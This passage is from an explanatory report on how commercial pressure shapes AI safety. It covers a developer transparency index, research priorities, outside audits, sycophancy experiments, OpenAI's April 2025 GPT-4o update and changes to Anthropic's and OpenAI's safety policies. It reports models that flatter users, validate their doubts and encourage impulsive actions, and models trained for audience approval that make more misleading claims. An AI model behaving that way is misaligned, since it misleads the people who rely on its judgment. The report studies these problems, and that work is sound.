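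The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens when people use the model. Companies met 17.8 of them on average, but their scores varied widely by subject. The table shows the share of indicators that five frontier developers met, with IBM, the highest scorer overall, for comparison. The last row, on risks, comes from a separate group of indicators about the model itself.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
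|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and guidance for customers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 100% | 75% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 60% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Monitoring and incidents after release | 71% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Who uses the model and in which products | 14% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 86% | 29% |
| How much people use it, and for what | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 25% |
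| Risks and how the company tested for them | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 32% |

Developers are fairly open about what customers should do but much less open about what happens afterwards. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A log helps the records firm find out why its product started behaving differently, but does not help it prepare for the change.

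Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four, including Anthropic and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results attract customers, while evidence of risk could invite lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation should instead reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. Both effects are possible, because records can be evidence of care or of negligence, depending on what the company did. A developer that is unsure how a court would judge it may prefer to publish little.

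The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of this fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline looks real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic was one of those that stopped, so the researchers had to compile its report from public sources.

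IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, but both want customers, so the need for growth does not easily explain the gap. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation in scores to how much each company prioritizes transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. The researchers suspect these large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

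### What developers study

Developers might be investigating deployers' problems even if they disclose little about each model. Strauss and colleagues looked for such work in 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. To find papers on safety and reliability, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "testing", then had an AI model check the matches. An OpenAI model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight subjects.

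The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of which takes place before release. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias. A separate keyword search covered topics that matter once people rely on a model, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. These topics made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. After dividing credit for papers with authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues counted nine company papers on medical settings and 53 from universities.

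Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to commercial incentives. A developer that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers and attract regulatory scrutiny or lawsuits. Alignment research carries less risk and can also improve the product. They add that companies have brought their research and product teams closer together.

The universities' record weakens this explanation. Universities have no models to sell, so they should have done much better if sales were the main cause, but 94% of their papers also fell outside the high-risk topics. Strauss and colleagues also used two AI models to examine the papers on testing more closely, and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with use after release, with similar proportions for companies and universities.

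Missing data could explain part of the universities' record, because developers hold the logs of how people use their models. If so, developers' commercial caution might be limiting university research as well as their own. Strauss and colleagues also argue that many researchers, at both universities and developers, sincerely believe the model itself is the main source of danger and prioritize unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. A researcher with that view would study alignment before discharge summaries even without commercial pressure.

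The topics that companies did study fit the growth explanation better. Papers on factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice quickly, made up about 1.6% of company output and 0.8% of university output. Papers on medical settings made up 0.6% of company output and 1.5% of university output. These percentages are based on a few dozen papers, so they are suggestive at most.

Publication counts also omit some of developers' research. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, in which developers report tests of a particular model, and a company could study medical errors thoroughly without publishing anything. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite press reporting that it may have held back research for competitive reasons. Private research could still benefit patients if it led to a better model, but the hospital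 could not use it to compare suppliers.

The keyword search was also narrow. It counted a paper as medical only if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could easily miss a study of diagnosis. The true share of relevant research is therefore probably higher than 4%, although the same problem affects the universities' figure.

### What business customers have won

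Demand from businesses seems to make some developers more open. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that also serve consumers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product.

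Other differences between the companies may matter as much. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, but scored 39. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to develop, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect than the makers of frontier models. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses focused on enterprise customers.

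Deployers have had clearer success in getting copyright protection. IBM and Google were among the companies that offered copyright indemnities before Anthropic did, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Users of free products generally do not get this protection, which suggests that developers offer it to win paying customers. It is also relatively cheap to offer, because a developer already faces copyright claims over the data it used to train the model. An indemnity for medical errors would expose the developer to losses that now fall mostly on others.

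Customers have also gained control over their data. Anthropic is not allowed to train models on what its business customers submit or receive, and it must keep that material confidential. Developers have sought certifications too, such as the one Anthropic obtained in January 2025 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A hospital can learn from such a certificate that the company has a system for managing risks, but not how often the model makes mistakes.

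Strict confidentiality may make other needs harder to meet. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lacked information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in disclosing usage data, partly because it published findings from a million consumer conversations. But Strauss and colleagues note that the tool behind those findings covered users of Anthropic's own app, not business customers who connect to the model directly. If developers cannot see discharge summaries, they will struggle to discover that many hospitals have the same problem. Hospitals could report errors without handing over patients' files, but someone would have to set up and run the reporting scheme.

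Business customers have been most successful at getting protections from developers where their lawyers can foresee a specific loss, such as a copyright suit or a leak of patient data. They have had less success getting relevant test results, warnings about model changes, incident reports or access for auditors. Large customers may obtain these privately, but a hospital that buys AI through a records firm has to rely on what that firm can negotiate.

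### The case for outside audits

An independent auditor could examine a developer once on behalf of thousands of deployers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors interview staff and see confidential material such as model internals, training processes and records of safety decisions. Auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its conduct with the law, its own policies and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended errors, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

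Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors mainly examine particular systems and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level, the highest in current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. They say the most advanced developers should soon aim for the second level, where auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to make them possible.

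The proposal accounts for how quickly models change. Each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would expire when those conditions were no longer met. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, and automated checks would monitor for changes in between. A hospital could then at least learn that an assurance it had relied on was out of date.

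An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want other ways of paying for audits, and an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models. Their experience is useful, but buyers and regulators should want independent evidence on what audits cost and how many problems they find.

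Deployers are unlikely to bring about such audits on their own. All of them would benefit from a good audit, but each would prefer that another customer bargain for it. A developer that agreed might also have to delay a release while its rivals went ahead. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. If a large public contract depended on passing an audit, developers would have a financial reason to accept one. Governments could also require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask about safety. State legislators have proposed mandatory audits as well.

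Even a thorough audit of the developer could not show whether the records firm's product works for the hospital's patients. The records firm would still have to test its summaries against real files.

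## Experiments on optimising models for user approval

Contracts and publications can fit the growth explanation without proving it, because nobody can rerun a company's history without the pressure to grow. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and observe the effect. No one has experimented on a frontier developer, but researchers have tested whether people prefer a model that flatters them and how a model changes when it is trained to win their approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model that had been trained in a similar way, and later explained publicly what had gone wrong.

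### Flattery and its effect on judgment

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They added another experiment in the version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

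Researchers first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

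In the most realistic experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues told one version of the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants did not know which version they had. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

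The effects were larger when another 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. These participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering model. In the live conversations they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to remove its flattery. A user who comes back may renew a subscription. Developers also train models on users' ratings, so a model can learn to flatter even if nobody at the company wants it to.

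The comparison doesn't isolate the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot was instructed to disapprove. People accused of immoral conduct by a chatbot may want a different one even if they don't want flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral answers as approval. They also recorded what participants said they would do, which doesn't in itself earn a company money.

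### How much flattery users want

Later experiments filled part of this gap. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

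Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. One version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to flatter the user, one gently and one heavily. A simulated user then disputed the model's answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, accuracy was 59.6% for the version with no special instructions, 81.9% for the version told to prioritise accuracy, and 8.7% for the version told to flatter heavily.

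About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary version, but the study could easily have missed a small difference because each version had roughly 50 people per task. There was also no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails.

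Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give more reason to doubt that users want ever more flattery. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Some participants then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a more sycophantic one and some with none. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But talking to it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions, by 0.22 standard deviations, and slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the gap to widen.

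The extra flattery cancelled most of this benefit. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Investing is a less emotional subject than a quarrel with a relative, which may explain some of the difference from Cheng and colleagues' results. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot.

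These results are compatible if ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like. A developer would then gain little by adding flattery but lose approval by removing it. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear upward trend. This would be expected if developers had settled near that point, but also if criticism had stopped them from adding more flattery.

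Technical limits explain less of this problem than of some other safety problems. Naveed and Fain made the model much harder to argue out of a correct answer by changing only its instructions. The records firm could do the same, so that the model would keep the correct drug name when a tired doctor insisted on the wrong one. But if doctors found the product disrespectful, the firm might lose the hospital to a competitor with a more agreeable one. The pressure to please would then come from the firm's own customers as well as from the developer.

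### Training models to win an audience

The flattery experiments show what users reward but do not train a model on those rewards. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this on a small scale with two freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models separately for sales, election campaigns and social media. For sales, the method worked as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes competing sales pitches, reasoning before each one.
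2. Twenty simulated customers read two pitches and choose between them. Another model, GPT-4o mini, plays every customer, with a different biography each time.
3. El and Zou discard the losing pitch and train the model to make the winning one, and the reasoning behind it, more likely.
4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the customers thought of both pitches.

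El and Zou used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. They measured success by how often the trained model beat the untrained version, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. GPT-4o compared each message with the source material and flagged false or misleading claims. The method did not reward claims for being false, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The results below are for the text-feedback variant.

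| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with misleading or false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but by very different amounts. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, while Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 17 to 49. In the sixth case, Llama's posts became more truthful as they became more popular. Populist rhetoric in the campaign messages also increased, though it is debatable whether that is a harm.

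El and Zou report in their abstract a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the sales figure is a lead in head-to-head contests, so it does not mean a shop would sell 6.3% more.

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result, but the check covered only one model in one setting. When El and Zou described the audience by facts such as age and income instead of biographies, the trained models still won more contests, and misleading sales claims and populism still increased. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

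The simulated customers also lack most of the powers that Askell and colleagues thought necessary for a market to reward safety. They cannot open the parcel and find that the watch case is not silicone, then return it and warn others. El and Zou accept that real people might penalise fabrications that a simulated audience misses. Because they compared their models with an untrained one, some of the change could also come from the extra training itself rather than from optimising for approval. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to separate the two causes.

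In this experiment, the seller, candidate or influencer has the incentive, and any of them might adapt a developer's model. The developer can sometimes stop them. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the election material, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case involved real users and a model already on sale. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects what the model learns.

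The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.63. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.60.

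Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

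The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

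OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. A deployer can likewise miss an important change if its supplier considers the change too minor to mention.

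The new signal cannot be the only source of the flattery, because GPT-4o gave flattering replies before the update. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024 and used its verdicts on the Reddit quarrels as the flattering replies in their second set of experiments. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that people were already writing to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 about astonishing conversations with a chatbot that seemed to understand them as no person had. The update appears to have strengthened a trait that earlier training had produced.

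The episode also does not isolate the effect of commercial pressure, since a charity that wanted to help its users might train on their ratings and make the same mistake. The quick withdrawal counts against the simplest version of the growth explanation, because OpenAI gave up a model that had done well in its user test. But it did so after a public backlash, which a company that wants to grow has reason to fear. Such a company may therefore still have an incentive to keep flattery that people do not notice.

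### A target for daily users

Later reporting connects ChatGPT's personality more directly to growth. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times investigation, which cites four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. In October 2025, according to those employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. He said that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

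The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* links the target to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which only extraordinary revenue growth could justify. The announcement came six months after the April update, so it cannot have caused the update. It suggests that OpenAI had accepted some loss of appeal in exchange for safety and then felt the effects. The target did not require more flattery, since a faster or more accurate chatbot could also attract users.

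OpenAI and the Times disagree about how clear the warnings were in April. The Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model and that the company overruled them. OpenAI says its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. It blames the reward signals, weak tests and its misreading of user feedback, and does not mention growth targets. In both accounts, the company released the model despite doubts among some of its staff.

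### A rule that nobody had to weaken

OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the update. But no release test measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could still pass. Training for approval changed the model's behaviour without anyone editing the document, so a study that looked only for weaker wording in company rules would have missed the change.

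The promised tests and the power to block a launch would make the rule stricter in substance, though OpenAI would still be judging its own results. Company safety policies offer little extra protection because they focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI completed its planned checks but gave too little weight to the one that hinted at a problem, so this failure differs from a case of shortened safety testing.

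Commercial pressure can reach a model through training within weeks, because developers turn user ratings into rewards. Standards and laws change only when people draft, negotiate and approve them, and none of the experiments examined that process. The results also do not show whether a growing company would lobby for or against limits on sycophancy. If frankness drives users away, the company may oppose such limits, or it may welcome them because they would force its rivals to be equally frank.

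Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model is released, and they describe the harm as currently unregulated. El and Zou point out that US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a seller who used one of the models they trained could be breaking the law. No comparable rule covers a chatbot that tells someone they were right to snub a friend. Before 2025, researchers knew little about how such flattery affects ordinary users, which is enough to explain the gap without lobbying.

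## Revisions of company safety policies, and outside scores of them

OpenAI's sycophantic update changed a model's behaviour while the written rule against flattery stayed the same. By contrast, outsiders can study how the rules in company safety policies change, because developers publish successive versions. If the need for growth shapes these policies, we would expect developers to be quickest to weaken promises that could delay a release, especially when those promises are about to take effect.

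### Anthropic's original pledge

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

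The pledge depended on tests that would give early warning. Anthropic planned to run them every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would give a warning from 100 units. A model that passed at 99 units would be due for its next test at 396, before it became dangerous.

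Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. The hospital would therefore have kept using an existing model for its discharge summaries, and Anthropic would have lost only the revenue from newer models.

The table compares this policy with version 3.4, from July 2026, as set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

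| Subject | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
| A competitor's model is dangerous | This does not excuse a dangerous model from Anthropic, except in an extreme emergency | A careless competitor close behind can free Anthropic from the duty to delay |
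| Paying for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances to allow one | No such promise |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic defines each level before training models at the level below | Developers should make a "strong argument" for safety, without a fixed list of safeguards |
| Reports | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Anthropic publishes an assessment of overall risk every three to six months |
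| Outside checks on compliance | Not among the procedural commitments | A third party reviews compliance with procedures about once a year |

### Earlier changes to the pledge

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges lapses in following its testing plan: one round of tests finished three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

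A technical limit is a good explanation for why Anthropic dropped the margin. The company also replaced its predefined tests with a requirement to show that a model was still far enough from danger, which may be just as much work. The longer interval is harder to interpret because it could lead to better tests but would also save staff time.

A less noticeable change in version 2.0 broadened an exception for emergencies. In 2023 Anthropic had said it might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how a footnote extended this to competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did,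 it would also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

The pledge therefore already depended on what competitors did by late 2024, but readers could easily miss this. The opening of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

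Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal one. This may be right, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive requirement would also have removed it just as the standard came into force, and Anthropic cited no new test result to explain the change.

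### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protection for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but strong protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation to the industry.

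The July 2026 text requires Anthropic to delay a model, if necessary, in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a similar argument. It must then match their overall level of protection.

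Neither situation covers the case that seems to worry Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even when it has not promised one, but that leaves the decision open. The first situation may also be rare, since Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models. The policy resembles the race model, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

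Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause might not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
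- Governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest of its security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The first reason explains why Anthropic stopped relying on precise thresholds, but not why it dropped the pause. Anthropic had previously responded to uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards, and could have kept doing so. The third reason is stronger, because a company that promises something impossible will eventually have to stop work or break its promise. But this reason applies only to the most demanding safeguards.

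Competition is therefore central to Anthropic's explanation. The company describes the losses from a long pause in terms of safety research and public benefit, but it would also lose customers and revenue. Sincere belief and commercial interest again favor the same choice, though Anthropic acknowledges some tension between them. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals partly because safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

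The timing gives some support to the growth explanation, because Anthropic removed a requirement shortly before it might have applied. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the next threshold for AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. A model would have crossed that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

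But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and the new policy requires similar reports regularly. In the same month, Anthropic accepted a loss of government business rather than loosen its limits on military use. A company that simply gave way to commercial pressure would probably not have done so. The dates of funding rounds are also weak evidence that commercial pressure shaped the policy, because a company growing this quickly is nearly always raising money or about to.

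### What critics made of it

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged its reputation and perhaps brought in regulators, whereas admitting the risks in a report and defending the release there will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. Some critics felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

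They became more positive about Anthropic's revised policy on closer reading, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They consider an honest, weaker policy better than a strict one the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic has not lowered the safeguards it already uses, and it now promises to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better protection if the cost is similar.

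The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by the risks that competitors create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could still have made firmer promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a set capability level. Neither step depends on what competitors do. The two also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Its lobbying would then be a better test of its sincerity than its policy, because strict rules for everyone would remove the danger that it says prevents it from pausing alone.

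Anthropic has made further changes since February, some of them stricter. In April it let the Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to expert-backed teams. That makes the threshold harder to reach, but another change makes it easier, because the weapon now has to be only as destructive as COVID-19 instead of far worse.

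In July it agreed to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but allowed fewer employees to read the full versions. It also clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for AI research merely by preventing a slowdown in overall progress.

Since 2023, Anthropic has mostly tightened its rules on reporting and oversight and loosened the ones that could stop a model. The main exceptions are two thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025, for AI research and for state weapons programmes. In February 2026 it replaced or rewrote both, and turned much of the protection attached to them into advice to the industry. Growth incentives seem to explain this pattern better than new evidence alone, although the difficulty of testing models could have produced some of it.

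### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published its first safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025 as the *Preparedness Framework*. The second version covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ability counts as "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger of that kind and as "Critical" if it creates a new one. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with a High ability and while developing one with a Critical ability.

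A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI described the clause in its announcement as a response to shifts in the "frontier landscape".

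Suppose a competitor releases a model that will guide a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI blocks such requests with a filter that also blocks some legitimate biologists, who then switch to the competitor. OpenAI could relax its filter if it judged that would-be attackers already had all the help they needed. Its filter would still have to be better than the competitor's, but even a weak one would qualify if the competitor had none. The more dangerous the competitor's model, the easier it is to argue that a small relaxation adds no risk. If several developers adopted the same clause, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them.

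Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023. It excluded other companies' language models when measuring how much danger its own models added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI uses the same phrase to explain why its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. That condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, but doesn't prevent it from lowering them.

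OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this affects a decision. A competitor's dangerous model could therefore influence a release even if OpenAI never used the clause.

### What else OpenAI changed

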